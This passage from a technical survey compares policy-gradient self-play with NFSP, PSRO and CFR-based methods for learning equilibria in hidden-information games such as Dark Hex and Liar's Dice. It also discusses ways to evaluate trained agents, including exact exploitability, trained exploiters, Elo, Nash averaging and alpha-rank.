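NFSP adds an average strategy and PSRO adds a population of past agents because agents that simply learn against each other were expected to cycle through strategies. Rudolph and colleagues doubt that these additions are necessary. Their "policy gradient hypothesis" is that, in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information, a properly tuned generic policy-gradient method trained by self-play does at least as well as deep learning methods built on fictitious play, double oracle or counterfactual regret minimisation. If they are right, an agent needs only a reward for randomness and a limit on the size of each update, and its latest strategy can be used directly, without averaging, a population or an equilibrium solver.

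The best-known method of this kind is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO estimates each action's advantage, meaning how much better the action does than the strategy's average, and raises or lowers the action's probability accordingly. It limits each update by ignoring any further gain once the ratio of the new probability to the old one leaves a narrow range, such as 0.9 to 1.1. It usually adds an entropy bonus to keep the strategy random.

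### Magnetic mirror descent

Magnetic mirror descent, a policy-gradient method that Samuel Sokota and colleagues published in 2023, makes it easier to see why this recipe might work. At each decision point, it replaces the current strategy π_t with the strategy π that maximises

Σ π(a) q(a) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_t)

Here q(a) is the value of action a against the opponent's current strategy, and KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/ρ(a)] measures how far π is from ρ.

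The first term favours actions with high values, and by itself would put all the probability on the best action, as a greedy DQN does. The second term pulls the strategy towards a reference strategy ρ, called the magnet, with strength α. If the magnet is uniform, this pull acts like an entropy bonus. The third term penalises distance from the current strategy, so a small η means small steps.

With a uniform magnet, the solution is simple. Let L be the log-odds of one action against another, ln[π(a)/π(b)], and let d be the difference between their values, q(a) − q(b). Then

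new L = (L + ηd) / (1 + αη)

If α is zero, the log-odds add up all past differences in value. This is Hedge, the discrete-time version of the replicator dynamics, and it cycles in zero-sum games. If α is positive, dividing by 1 + αη gives older differences less weight, which damps the cycling.

Matching pennies shows the size of the effect. Suppose the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, both players update simultaneously with η = 0.1, and play is near the equilibrium. With α = 0, the distance from equilibrium (in log-odds) grows by about 0.12% per step and doubles every 555 steps. With α = 0.05, it shrinks by about 0.37% per step, so about 1,230 steps reduce it a hundredfold. The step size also has to be small relative to α. In this game the players converge only if η is less than about 8α, so with α = 0.05 and η = 0.5 they would spiral outwards.

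The drawback is that the strategies settle at a quantal response equilibrium instead of a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies the two coincide because both are uniform. In the two-by-two game used earlier to illustrate minimax-Q, the row player chooses row 1 with probability 0.4 at the Nash equilibrium. At α = 0.1 that probability settles at 0.409, and exploitability is 0.016. In any matrix game with A actions per player, neither player can gain more than α ln A by deviating from the quantal response equilibrium.

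Weakening the pull during training reduces this error, as does moving the magnet. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of PPO whose magnet is a running average of the agent's own network weights. If the strategy and the magnet converge to the same point, the pull disappears, and all the actions the agent still uses must have equal values.

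*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) cites proofs that regularised policy gradients find an approximate Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum sequential game in time polynomial in the number of states. No such theorem covers PPO with neural networks.

### The connection to softened Q-values

At a resting point of magnetic mirror descent, π equals π_t, so the third term is zero and the solution is π(a) ∝ ρ(a) exp(q(a)/α). With a uniform magnet, this is the softmax rule at temperature α, so a softmax Q-learner has the same resting points.

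In a matrix game, the two methods can even follow the same path. Suppose a Q-learner uses softmax at temperature α and, in each round, moves its estimate for every action a fraction s of the way towards that action's current value. Its log-odds are the difference between two estimates divided by α, so they change by

new L = (1 − s) L + s d/α

With s = αη/(1 + αη), this is exactly the magnetic mirror descent update. For α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, s is about 0.005. A Q-learner that changes its estimates slowly and softens its choices therefore already does what the challengers recommend.

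A standard DQN departs from this ideal because it acts greedily apart from random exploration and updates only the values of actions it has taken. It also computes its target as if it will take the highest-valued action at its next decision, whereas an agent that plays a mixed strategy should average the action values at that decision over the mixture.

Approximation errors may also harm a Q-network more than PPO, because the Q-network's softmax mixture is very sensitive to them at low temperatures. PPO estimates advantages largely from the rewards that followed, so much of its error is random and cancels over many small steps. A Q-network's errors can persist, because the network generalises between information states and learns from its own estimates. This is a reason to expect policy gradients to do better in practice, but it needs testing.

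### Seven algorithms on five large games

Most earlier comparisons measured exploitability only in small games such as Leduc poker. In larger games, researchers usually played agents against each other, but the results are hard to interpret when they are non-transitive. Rudolph and colleagues therefore wrote software that computes exact exploitability in under two minutes for five games with millions of information states.

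In phantom tic-tac-toe, players can't see each other's marks. A player who picks an occupied cell learns that it is taken and must pick another; in the "abrupt" version, the player loses the turn instead. Dark Hex applies the same rules, in both versions, to Hex on a 3 × 3 board, where each player tries to connect a different pair of opposite edges. In Liar's Dice, each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice, and the players make rising claims about all four dice until one calls the other a liar.

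| Game | Information states | Value to the first player |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 15.7 million | 0.02 |
| Dark Hex | 6.1 million | 1.00 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.3 million | 0.38 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 million | 0.67 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 million | 0.55 |

They compared seven algorithms. Three were generic policy-gradient methods: PPO, a variant called phasic policy gradient (PPG), and magnetic mirror descent, implemented as PPO with one extra term. The other four were NFSP, PSRO, ESCHER (a neural form of regret minimisation) and R-NaD, a more specialised policy-gradient method with regularisation.

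For each algorithm on each game, they tried 50 configurations with three random seeds each. Each configuration multiplied most of the default settings by random powers of two, from one eighth to eight. They then took the five configurations with the lowest average exploitability and trained each again with ten new seeds, so that lucky runs in the first stage would not inflate the final results. The first stage took 5,250 runs and the second took 1,750, each 10 million steps long.

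The three generic methods did best and were about equal. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was not competitive in any game, and PSRO did poorly in most. Matches between the trained agents gave a similar ranking.

PSRO's only notable success was in Dark Hex, where several configurations found an exact equilibrium with some seeds but not with others. In this game the first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins, and the second player loses whatever they do, so any strategy is optimal for them. An equilibrium therefore requires no mixing, and a greedy DQN can represent such an equilibrium without a population.

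Training each new PSRO agent for longer did not help. Rudolph and colleagues raised the range of training lengths from 125–8,000 games per agent to 2,500–160,000 and repeated the search on every game except Liar's Dice. The median exploitability was then 1, the worst possible score, in all four games, and even the best tenth of configurations got worse. A likely reason is that longer training for each agent allows fewer agents within 10 million steps.

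The study also suggests why PPO had looked weak in earlier work. The policy-gradient methods did best on average with an entropy coefficient between 0.05 and 0.2, but the defaults in seven popular libraries range from 0 to 0.01. A researcher who ran PPO with a library's default settings would have gotten poor results and might have blamed the method.

### How far the result reaches

Rudolph and colleagues say that they have not established the hypothesis. Four of their five games are similar. They tested only the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, although both have many later variants. Better settings may lie outside the ranges they searched, and preliminary runs suggested that every algorithm would keep improving after 10 million steps.

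The experimental design may also have favoured the policy-gradient methods. These started from an entropy coefficient of 0.05, which earlier work on magnetic mirror descent had found effective on similar games, whereas many of NFSP's defaults came from an example for Leduc poker. The policy-gradient methods also trained one network for both players, while NFSP and PSRO trained a separate network for each. These choices probably don't explain PSRO's near-maximal exploitability, but they could account for some of NFSP's smaller deficit.

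Of the seven algorithms, only NFSP and PSRO contain a DQN, and both use it to learn best responses. The study didn't test a DQN in plain self-play, or a Q-learner with softmax exploration or any other form of regularisation. It therefore shows that two older ways of using a DQN did worse than tuned policy gradients on these games at this training length. It can't show whether the DQN or the procedure around it caused the worse results, since no run replaced the DQN inside NFSP or PSRO with a different learner.

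### Q-networks and PPO with and without NFSP

Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo (2026) come closer to separating the two in *BluffJAX*, a library of card and bluffing games that run in parallel on graphics processors. As a demonstration, they trained PPO and a parallelised Q-network (PQN) both in ordinary self-play and as the best-response learner inside NFSP. PQN is a modern simplification of DQN that replaces the replay memory and target network with fresh experience from many games at once, in this case 1,024.

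PPO and PQN were each trained with and without NFSP, using 10 million samples and ten seeds for each combination. In Kuhn poker, plain PPO and plain PQN were clearly less exploitable than uniformly random play, which has an exploitability of 0.458, but their exploitability tended to oscillate. Adding NFSP improved both learners in Kuhn and Leduc poker, although neither came close to equilibrium in Leduc.

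This seems to contradict the policy gradient hypothesis, but the PPO settings appear to include an entropy coefficient of zero. Theory predicts that PPO without an entropy bonus will cycle, and Rudolph and colleagues found that it does badly. The Q-network explored by the epsilon-greedy rule, so it wasn't regularised either. The experiment is good evidence that averaging helps both Q-networks and policy gradients when they aren't regularised, but it doesn't show whether averaging would still help PPO with a tuned entropy bonus.

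Inside NFSP, the Q-network did fairly well compared with PPO. Reddi and colleagues tested both in six larger games against a fixed opponent, which they had trained with PPO inside NFSP. The PPO version had the better average in three of the six games, and its leads were larger than the Q-network's. Results against a single opponent are weak evidence about exploitability, but they give no reason to think that the choice of best-response learner is decisive.

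### A Q-network that evaluates instead of acting

Fan and Farina use action values within policy-gradient self-play. PPO usually estimates advantages from a network's prediction of each state's value and the rewards that follow. Those rewards depend on actions that the players later choose at random. This noise mostly fades for a single agent in a fixed environment as the agent becomes more certain of what to do, but it persists in a game with a mixed equilibrium because the players keep randomizing.

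In matching pennies, suppose the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1, the first player has chosen heads, and the second player picks at random. Heads and tails are both worth 0 to the first player, so the true advantage of heads is 0. But if PPO estimates the advantage from the full sampled outcome, it gets 1 or −1, depending on the second player's choice, even if its state values are exactly right.

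Fan and Farina's method, variance-reduced policy optimisation (VRPO), instead trains a network to predict the value of each action. The network takes both players' hidden information as input, which is legitimate because it is used only in training. After each later move, the method subtracts the predicted value of the action taken and adds the average predicted value under the player's strategy. In the example, the network predicts 1 if the coins match and −1 if they don't, so the noise cancels and the estimated advantage is 0.

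The Q-network's learning target replaces the maximum in ordinary Q-learning with an average over the players' current strategies, as a softened Q-learner requires. The network also trains on a replay memory of the last 64 batches of games. It resembles a DQN in these respects, but a separate policy network chooses the actions.

Fan and Farina measured exact exploitability on three of the same large games. They report that VRPO was more than 15% less exploitable than each of four tuned policy-gradient methods. However, the default regularisation strength, 0.1, was the best setting for VRPO but not for most of the other methods. They also tested every method at four strengths, and the table below shows each method's best result (lower is better). Independent PPO and multi-agent PPO differ in whether the value network sees all players' information.

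| Method | Abrupt Dark Hex | Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | Liar's Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| VRPO | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.099 |
| Multi-agent PPO | 0.095 | 0.103 | 0.114 |
| Independent PPO | 0.110 | 0.105 | 0.102 |
| Magnetic mirror descent | 0.115 | 0.113 | 0.103 |
| Phasic policy gradient | 0.110 | 0.120 | 0.108 |

In this comparison, VRPO's lead over the best rival falls to between 3% and 14%, and the gap in Liar's Dice is within the margin of error. The strength of regularisation mattered much more than the choice of method. In abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe, VRPO's exploitability fell from 0.325 to 0.089 when the strength was raised from 0.02 to 0.1. This supports the claim that earlier studies failed to tune regularisation, but the support isn't fully independent, because Gabriele Farina also worked on the 7,000-run study.

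The method also works in games too large to compute exploitability exactly. In Dou Dizhu, a three-player Chinese card game, VRPO beat the previous best program, PerfectDou, after about 40% as much training. In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, it played a million hands against Slumbot, a strong poker program, and won 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Fan and Farina acknowledge that this is not a decisive win.

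### When entropy is not enough for exploration

An entropy bonus makes an agent try different actions at each decision, but that doesn't guarantee it will find a long sequence of correct actions. Lanier and colleagues tested this by turning each decision in Kuhn poker and a four-card version of Goofspiel into a walk across a grid. To bet, for example, the player must reach the "bet" square in the minimum number of steps. A player who fails to reach any action's square in time forfeits the game, which is worse than any ordinary loss.

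The opponent can't see or affect the walk, so the strategic problem is unchanged, and exploitability can still be calculated exactly from how often the player ends on each square. Without the walks, regularised PPO reached low exploitability in both games. When each walk took 10 steps, its exploitability in Goofspiel stalled at about 4 to 6. At 20 steps it stayed near 6, which means the agents had learned essentially nothing. This was the best result from a search over 56 configurations for the uniform magnet and 200 for the moving one.

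The remedy was to start some training games from mid-game positions in 1,000 recorded games. The recorded players walked correctly but chose their bets and bids at random, so the recordings contained no good strategy to copy. Exploitability then kept falling even with 20-step walks.

Starting training games in the middle can change the game when information is hidden. Suppose a player must guess which of two moves the opponent has secretly made. If training starts just after that move, the recordings determine how often each move occurs, and the player learns to respond to those frequencies instead of to the opponent's strategy. In a game that Lanier and colleagues designed to show this problem, training only from recorded positions left exploitability above 0.7. Starting half of the games normally, and giving the network the type of start as an input, greatly reduced the error.

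The experiments did not include a Q-learner. A DQN would also struggle to complete a 20-step walk by chance, since epsilon-greedy exploration is no more directed than an entropy bonus. Its replay memory would let it learn repeatedly from a rare success, whereas PPO discards each batch after a few updates. Nobody has tested whether this would help in these games.

### Regret minimisation with neural networks

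Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) is the strongest standard method when a table can hold the whole game. It keeps a running total of regret for each action at each information state. The next strategy plays only the actions with positive totals, in proportion to those totals. For example, totals of 3, 1 and −2 give probabilities of ¾, ¼ and 0.

Rudolph and colleagues ran several tabular methods on their games. After 512 iterations, discounted CFR had an exploitability of about 0.001 in abrupt Dark Hex and 0.0004 in abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe, while fictitious play with exact best responses still had exploitabilities of 0.19 and 0.29. NFSP's weak results may therefore be partly due to the slowness of fictitious play, and not only to errors in the DQN. The neural policy-gradient methods are also still far from what exact computation can achieve on the same games, although the tabular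 methods need to know the rules and go through the whole game in every iteration.

Deep CFR replaces the table with networks. It samples parts of the game tree, trains one network to predict the regrets, and trains another to imitate the average strategy, as NFSP does. In the experiments of Reddi and colleagues, it nearly converged in Kuhn poker but struggled in Leduc poker.

Learning only from complete games, without trying several actions at the same point, is even harder. The algorithm must divide each result by the probability of sampling that line of play. If a game involves ten decisions and each sampled action had probability ⅓, the result gets a weight of 3¹⁰ = 59,049. Networks have difficulty learning from such large and variable weights. ESCHER avoids them by learning the value of each full history, but it has to gather data with a uniformly random strategy, which may seldom visit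 the situations that matter. This may be why it did badly in the 7,000-run comparison.

Regret minimisation does much better when combined with search. ReBeL, a poker program, learns values with a neural network and solves a small part of the game before each move. In the BluffJAX tests on two-player Texas hold'em, both versions of NFSP typically lost to a ReBeL agent that had trained on half as many samples. However, ReBeL needs a model of the game, so the learners were not equally informed.

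### Algorithms discovered by language models

Language models have also improved the tabular methods. Li and colleagues, whose search for better PSRO solvers was described earlier, applied the same approach to CFR. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite the code that updates the regrets, turns them into a strategy and averages the strategies. After 1,000 iterations, the best resulting algorithm had lower exploitability than all the human-designed algorithms it was compared with in 15 of 18 games. In three-player Leduc poker, its exploitability fell below 0.001, while most of the others levelled off at higher values.

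Here too, the researchers simplified the result by hand. They kept three changes to ordinary CFR:

- It leaves the first 500 iterations out of the average strategy.
- It multiplies negative regrets by a factor between about ½ and ⅓ in every iteration, so an action that did badly in the past can quickly return.
- It gives extra weight to the latest regrets when choosing the next strategy, in anticipation of the opponent's next change.

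On the four games the search used for scoring, the simplified algorithm's exploitability was typically about six times that of the original. On the other 14, it was typically about a quarter lower than the original's, which suggests that the original had become too specialised for those four.

The 500-iteration delay was one of the most important changes, and it suggests a possible weakness in NFSP, whose reservoir gives early best responses the same weight as later ones. But Heinrich and Silver got noisy results when they favoured recent behaviour, so doing this may not work with neural networks. Li and colleagues did not compare any deep learning methods, and they reported results from only one run of the evolutionary search.

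A follow-up, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026), studies algorithms that search ahead during play. It ranks them in tournaments against 15 versions of Monte Carlo tree search, and in some games networks trained by PPO guide the search. The rankings measure playing strength at a given amount of search, so they don't show how a network should learn an equilibrium.

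### A decisive experiment

A single experiment could fill the gap left by existing studies. Rudolph and colleagues tuned extensively on large games, but they used the DQN only with an older procedure and the entropy bonus only with policy gradients. Reddi and colleagues tested two learners with each of two procedures, but they measured exploitability only on small games and apparently without regularisation.

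A better test would train both a Q-network and a policy-gradient learner in plain self-play, in self-play with tuned regularisation, and inside NFSP. The regularised Q-network would choose actions by softmax and average over its own strategy in the learning target. Every combination would get the same number of configurations, the same computing time and the same rule for sharing networks between players. Training should continue well beyond 10 million steps, because a method that averages its past strategies may improve more slowly at first and still end with lower exploitability.

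The five large games would allow exact scoring, but the comparison should also include other kinds of games, including some with long sequences of moves like those of Lanier and colleagues. If the regularised Q-network matched PPO, the weak results of NFSP and PSRO would reflect how those methods use a DQN. If it did worse than PPO under equal tuning, the more likely cause would be that accurate action values are hard to learn while the opponent is changing.

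## How to judge agents trained against each other

The simplest way to compare trained agents is to let them all play each other and rank them by average result. Suppose ten agents play rock-paper-scissors this way. Six always play scissors, two always rock and two always paper. A rock player beats six opponents, loses to two and ties with one, so it averages (6 − 2)/9 = 4/9. The scissors players average 0 and the paper players −4/9. The two rock players share first place, although no strategy is more exploitable than always playing rock. An agent that played uniformly at random would average 0 and finish behind them, even though it would be the only one playing an equilibrium strategy.

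Elo ratings, which chess and Go players use, predict that agent i beats agent j with probability 1/(1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400)), so a lead of 200 points means a 76% chance of winning. As Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) point out in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, an agent's rating rises if someone adds many copies of an opponent it beats. A single number per agent also can't represent a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In their data, a version of AlphaGo that used only its value network beat a version that used only its policy network in 70% of games. The policy version beat the Go program Zen almost every time, and Zen beat the value version in 60% of games. Elo predicted the wrong winner in two of these three pairings.

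Matches against a near-perfect opponent can mislead too. *Approximate exploitability* describes a policy-gradient agent that lost 0.72 chips per hand of Leduc poker to a near-equilibrium strategy. Best-responding opponents would have won about 2.4 per hand, slightly more than they would against uniformly random play. The near-equilibrium strategy won less because an equilibrium strategy protects against losses and isn't designed to exploit an opponent's mistakes.

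### Computing a best response exactly

Exploitability avoids these problems because it depends on the best possible reply to a strategy, not on which other agents are available. To find that reply, a program goes down the game tree and weights each history by the probability that chance and the fixed opponent take the actions leading to it. It then works back from the end of the game. At each of the responder's information states, it adds up each action's weighted payoffs over all the histories in that state and keeps the action with the highest total.

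Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker chooses every action at random, and the second player holds the queen and faces a bet. The first player has either the jack or the king. Each deal has probability 1/6 and the first player bets half the time, so each of these two histories has weight 1/12. Calling contributes 2/12 − 2/12 = 0 and folding contributes −1/12 − 1/12 = −1/6, so the best response is to call. A program that chose separately for each history would call against the jack and fold against the king, for a total of 2/12 − 1/12 = 1/12. This would overstate exploitability, because a real opponent can't see the first player's card.

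The calculation has to cover the whole game, which is demanding even for the board games in the 7,000-run comparison, which have 19 to 29 billion states each. Rudolph and colleagues made it feasible by storing strategies in sequence form and generating payoffs as needed instead of keeping them in memory. In Liar's Dice, players roll only at the start and all claims are public, so the program can process each sequence of claims once for all possible rolls. In the board games, it divides the work among processor threads after the first two moves, which can be made in 81 ways.

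Many studies report exploitability only for small games such as Leduc poker. In 10 million training steps, an agent can visit each of Leduc's 936 information states more than 10,000 times on average, so Leduc mainly tests whether the agent learns precise probabilities. Abrupt Dark Hex has 27 million information states, and the same number of steps can't reach even half of them. The agent has to play sensibly in situations it has never seen, and small errors in its probabilities matter less. A method that does well in Leduc may therefore do badly in a large game, or the reverse.

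Exploitability is also a coarse measure in games such as chess. A strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, because a best response beats both every time. The programs differ in how hard it is to find a winning line, which an exact calculation of exploitability doesn't measure.

### Training an exploiter

If the game tree is too large to compute an exact best response, researchers can freeze the agent and train a fresh DQN, or another learner, to beat it. No learner can win more on average than a best response, so its average winnings are a lower bound on how much the agent can lose. If the learner wins much more than the value of the game, the agent is far from equilibrium. If it doesn't, either the agent is hard to exploit or the learner is too weak to exploit it.

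Ding and colleagues tested their exploiting DQN by training it against exact equilibrium strategies in two small random games. In the first game, the DQN earned 0.26, while a best response earns 0.29. In the second, it earned 0.04 of a possible 0.13, missing about two thirds of the available reward, although the sampling error is large.

How much an exploiter wins also depends on the agent's particular weakness. The poker benchmark *OpenHoldem* (2020) includes both a learned exploiter and local best response, a method that needs less compute because it looks only one action ahead and assumes that both players just check or call afterwards. *Approximate exploitability* compared a local best response with a learner that also searches ahead. Both played no-limit Texas hold'em with a reduced set of bets against simple strategies whose exact losses are known. The results are in big blinds per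 game, added over both seats.

| Strategy tested | Best response | Learner with search | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Acts at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

Local best response did well against the player who always calls because its assumption about later play was exactly right. Against random play, it missed about a third of the possible winnings. Taking the higher result from the two methods gives a better bound than either alone.

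A best response is worth learning only when it is impossible to calculate exactly. In Leduc poker, computing the exact best response takes 30 microseconds, while learning an approximation took 150 seconds.

### Strong agents that lost to exploiters

A DQN can score well just because it has found a weakness in its training opponent. In *Does DQN really learn?*, He, Rammohan and colleagues (2022) trained a standard DQN for 45 million steps against the program built into Atari Pong. The DQN learned a shot towards the top or bottom of the screen that the program couldn't return. When they froze this DQN and trained a new opponent against it, the opponent reached the maximum score of 21 within about a million steps.

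He and colleagues also trained agents against their own earlier versions. One method picked the opponent at random from the last five saved versions, and the other always used the immediate predecessor. To measure an agent's robustness, they froze it, trained an opponent to beat it for six million steps, and recorded the opponent's score. By this measure, both methods produced agents that became harder to beat as training continued. An agent from the first method scored an average of 18.2 against the standard DQN after only half a million steps of training. These results show that varied opponents help, but not how close the better agents were to equilibrium, because the opponents trained to beat them had a fixed number of steps.

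Self-play doesn't guarantee robustness either, even at a superhuman level. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained exploiters against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The first exploiter, trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early. The researchers then added a rule that prevented this mistake and trained a second exploiter, which won by capturing a large ring of stones that KataGo failed to protect.

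The second exploiter won 95.7% of its games against the patched program searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting that makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It won 72% against the original program searching ten million positions per move. Training the exploiter took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. But both exploiters lose to human amateurs, so they would rank near the bottom of an ordinary league.

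Wang and colleagues trained their exploiters against early versions of KataGo first and moved to stronger ones as the exploiters improved, because a beginner that loses every game has little to learn from. *Approximate exploitability* describes a chess exploiter trained without such a sequence. It learned to beat early versions of an AlphaZero-style program but not later ones, apparently because it never won a game against them to learn from. The program's final version couldn't beat the conventional chess program Stockfish above level 5, so the exploiter's failure was weak evidence that the program was hard to beat.

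### Payoff tables and Nash averaging

When exploiters are too expensive, or researchers want to understand a whole group of agents, they can start from a table of results for every pair. Such a table reveals cycles that a ranking hides. Balduzzi and colleagues separate the two by converting win rates into log-odds A(i, j) and writing

A(i, j) = r(i) − r(j) + C(i, j)

where r(i) is the average of row i. The differences in r describe general strength, and C contains whatever they can't explain. In a table with one rock, one paper and one scissors player, every r is 0 and the results are entirely cyclic.

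Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues propose, treats the table as a two-player zero-sum matrix game in which each player picks an agent. It finds an equilibrium of this game, choosing the one with the most even probabilities if there are several. Each agent's rating is its average result against that equilibrium mixture. In the league of ten, the mixture gives a third of the probability to each kind of agent, or 1/18 to each scissors player and 1/6 to each of the others. All ten agents then have a rating of 0, and adding more scissors players doesn't change the ratings. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) calls this property clone invariance and notes that Elo lacks it.

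The same method can rate agents on a set of tasks. One player chooses an agent, and the other chooses a task that is hard for it. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to published scores of 20 agents, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari games. The human tied with the best agents. They conclude that average scores had favoured the programs because the collection contained few games that test skills specific to humans.

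The main objection to Nash averaging is that it still depends on which agents are in the table. If no paper player had entered the league, the rock players would have ranked highest. As in PSRO, a strategy outside the table may exploit the table's equilibrium.

A small change in results can also change the ratings sharply. Suppose A beats B by 1.5, B beats C by 1.5, and C beats A by 0.01. The three agents form a cycle, and all have a rating of 0. If a few more games shift the result between A and C so that A wins by 0.01, the equilibrium consists of A alone and B's rating drops to −1.5. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

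### Alpha-rank

*α-Rank* (2019) ranks agents by how long they would last in an evolutionary process. Koliou and Vouros (2025), in *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics*, describe the steps and apply the method to DQNs that they trained to follow different styles of play in a graph-colouring game. Each player's role has a population of m members that all use the same agent. Occasionally one member switches to another agent. If the newcomer earns Δ more than the current agent, it takes over the population with probability

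(1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−αmΔ))

where α sets the strength of selection. With m = 50, the newcomer takes over 63% of the time if αΔ = 1 and almost never if αΔ = −1. If the two agents earn the same, the probability is 1/m, or 2%. These probabilities define a random process that moves between combinations of agents, and the ranking is the share of time it spends at each combination. When α is large, the process nearly always moves to a better reply until it reaches a combination, or a cycle of combinations, that it can't leave.

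Alpha-rank gives a definite ranking even when results are cyclic, and it works for games with many players and general-sum payoffs. In 2026, Li and colleagues used it and a voting-based rating method to compare search algorithms on more than 400 games. Their chosen algorithm ranked first in all four groups of tests.

However, copies of an agent can distort the ranking. In the version with one population and strong selection, the ten agents from the league include six scissors players, two rock players and two paper players. Paper is therefore replaced by scissors faster than scissors is replaced by rock or rock by paper. The process spends 3/14 of its time at each rock player and 1/14 at each of the other agents, so the rock players again rank first.

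Alpha-rank is also sensitive to errors in the payoffs, as *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) explains. Under strong selection, the ranking depends mainly on which payoff is larger, not by how much. If one agent wins 50.5% of 1,000 games against another, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so saying which agent is stronger is little better than guessing. *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain* (2021) therefore limits its analysis to payoffs that can be told apart. The payoff table also becomes too large as the number of players grows. Six players with ten possible agents each give a million combinations, and *α^α-Rank* (2019) objects that calling the method tractable assumes this table is already available.

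### Do cycles disappear among strong players?

If cycles mattered only among weak players, a ranking would be good enough for strong agents. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that this is roughly true of games people enjoy. They picture a game as a spinning top whose height is skill and whose width is the amount of cycling. The top is widest at moderate skill and narrows towards both the best strategies and the worst, which try to lose.

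"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" predicts that cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are most common among agents of middling skill and rarer among very weak or very strong ones. The test is to find the equilibrium of a table of payoffs between agents, put the agents it uses into a first cluster, remove them, and repeat with the rest. Earlier clusters indicate greater skill, and a larger cluster indicates more cycling at that level. The paper reports finding the predicted pattern in nine games.

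They also prove that sequential games can contain enormous cycles. Players can use their early moves as a code to identify themselves, then deliberately win or lose depending on whom they face. A set of strategies can produce any pattern of wins and losses this way, as long as the game leaves enough moves for the code before the result is decided. In tic-tac-toe, any pattern among 47 strategies is possible. Go has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Players can't use a code in a matrix game such as rock-paper-scissors, because the first move ends the game.

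Few people would play these coded strategies, and the spinning-top account places them at moderate skill. The exploiters of KataGo are a more serious problem for this account. KataGo beats human professionals, the exploiter beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the exploiter. In the strict version of the account, every strategy beats all those in lower layers of the game, so a cycle must stay within one layer, and KataGo would have to share a layer with amateurs. A strong agent's typical opponents may still form few cycles, but that doesn't protect the agent from an opponent trained to beat it.

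### A protocol for a DQN study

The following steps would give reasonable evidence about a DQN in a two-player zero-sum game:

1. **Use new seeds for the final results.** After choosing the settings, train at least ten new agents and report every result. Reporting only the best run can be very misleading. If exploitability varied evenly between 0 and 1 across runs, the average run would score 0.5, but the best of five would average about 0.17.

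2. **Test the latest and the average strategy.** The two can differ greatly in exploitability. To play the average, draw one saved version at random for each whole game instead of averaging the versions' Q-values. State the exploration rate used in testing, because random moves change the strategy under test.

3. **Play separate runs against each other.** This is the zero-sum counterpart of joint-policy correlation. Pair the first player from each run with the second player from every other run. If all the runs reached equilibrium, every pairing would give the value of the game on average. If some first player earns 0.2 more than that value against a second player from another run, a best response to that second player would gain at least 0.2. Equal results prove little, since ten agents that all play rock would also tie.

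4. **Calculate exploitability exactly if possible.** If the full game is too large, do so on a smaller version with the same rules, and use that version to check how much of the true exploitability the learned exploiters find.

5. **Train several exploiters with a stated budget.** Report the number of games, the computing time, the random seeds and whether the exploiter can query the agent's network. Ding and colleagues used three random starts and 10,000 games for each of five trained agents, which proved too few games for Double Dunk. A DQN exploiter may share the tested agent's blind spots, so at least one exploiter should use a different method, such as a policy gradient or search. If an exploiter never wins, start it against earlier versions of the agent.

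6. **Measure each exploiter's winnings in fresh games.** The highest point on a noisy learning curve tends to overstate what the exploiter can earn, so it isn't a safe lower bound. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, it takes 10,000 games to reduce the standard error to 0.01. The full learning curve is still worth publishing because it shows how much training the exploiter needed.

The exploiters used for evaluation must also be ones the agent did not face in training. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) trains strategies to lose as little as possible to a set of learned responses, and Nash-DQN with exploiter also uses an exploiter in training. Doing well against those same opponents afterwards would show only that training had worked as intended.

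## What learning agents reach when their interests partly coincide

In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent that no exploiter can beat has nothing to gain from switching to a different equilibrium. When players' interests partly coincide, agents can reach an exact equilibrium and still do badly. The stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose a target, is a standard example:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
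| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Neither player gains by switching when both hunt stag, which gives each 4, or when both hunt hare, which gives each only 2. In a third equilibrium, each hunts stag two thirds of the time and gets 2⅔ on average. NashConv is zero in all three cases, so it can't be used to distinguish a good outcome from a poor one.

Like the two drivers at the crossing, agents can do badly together when they have learned strategies from different equilibria. A hunter who has learned to hunt stag gets 0 instead of 4 when paired with one who has learned to hunt hare. DORA probably did poorly among Diplomacy agents trained on human games for a similar reason.

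With three players, an equilibrium strategy can earn less than its equilibrium payoff even if payoffs add up to zero. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. If all three choose at random, everyone averages 0 and nobody can gain by changing alone. But if two of them always show heads, the third, still choosing at random, differs from them half the time and loses 1 per round on average.

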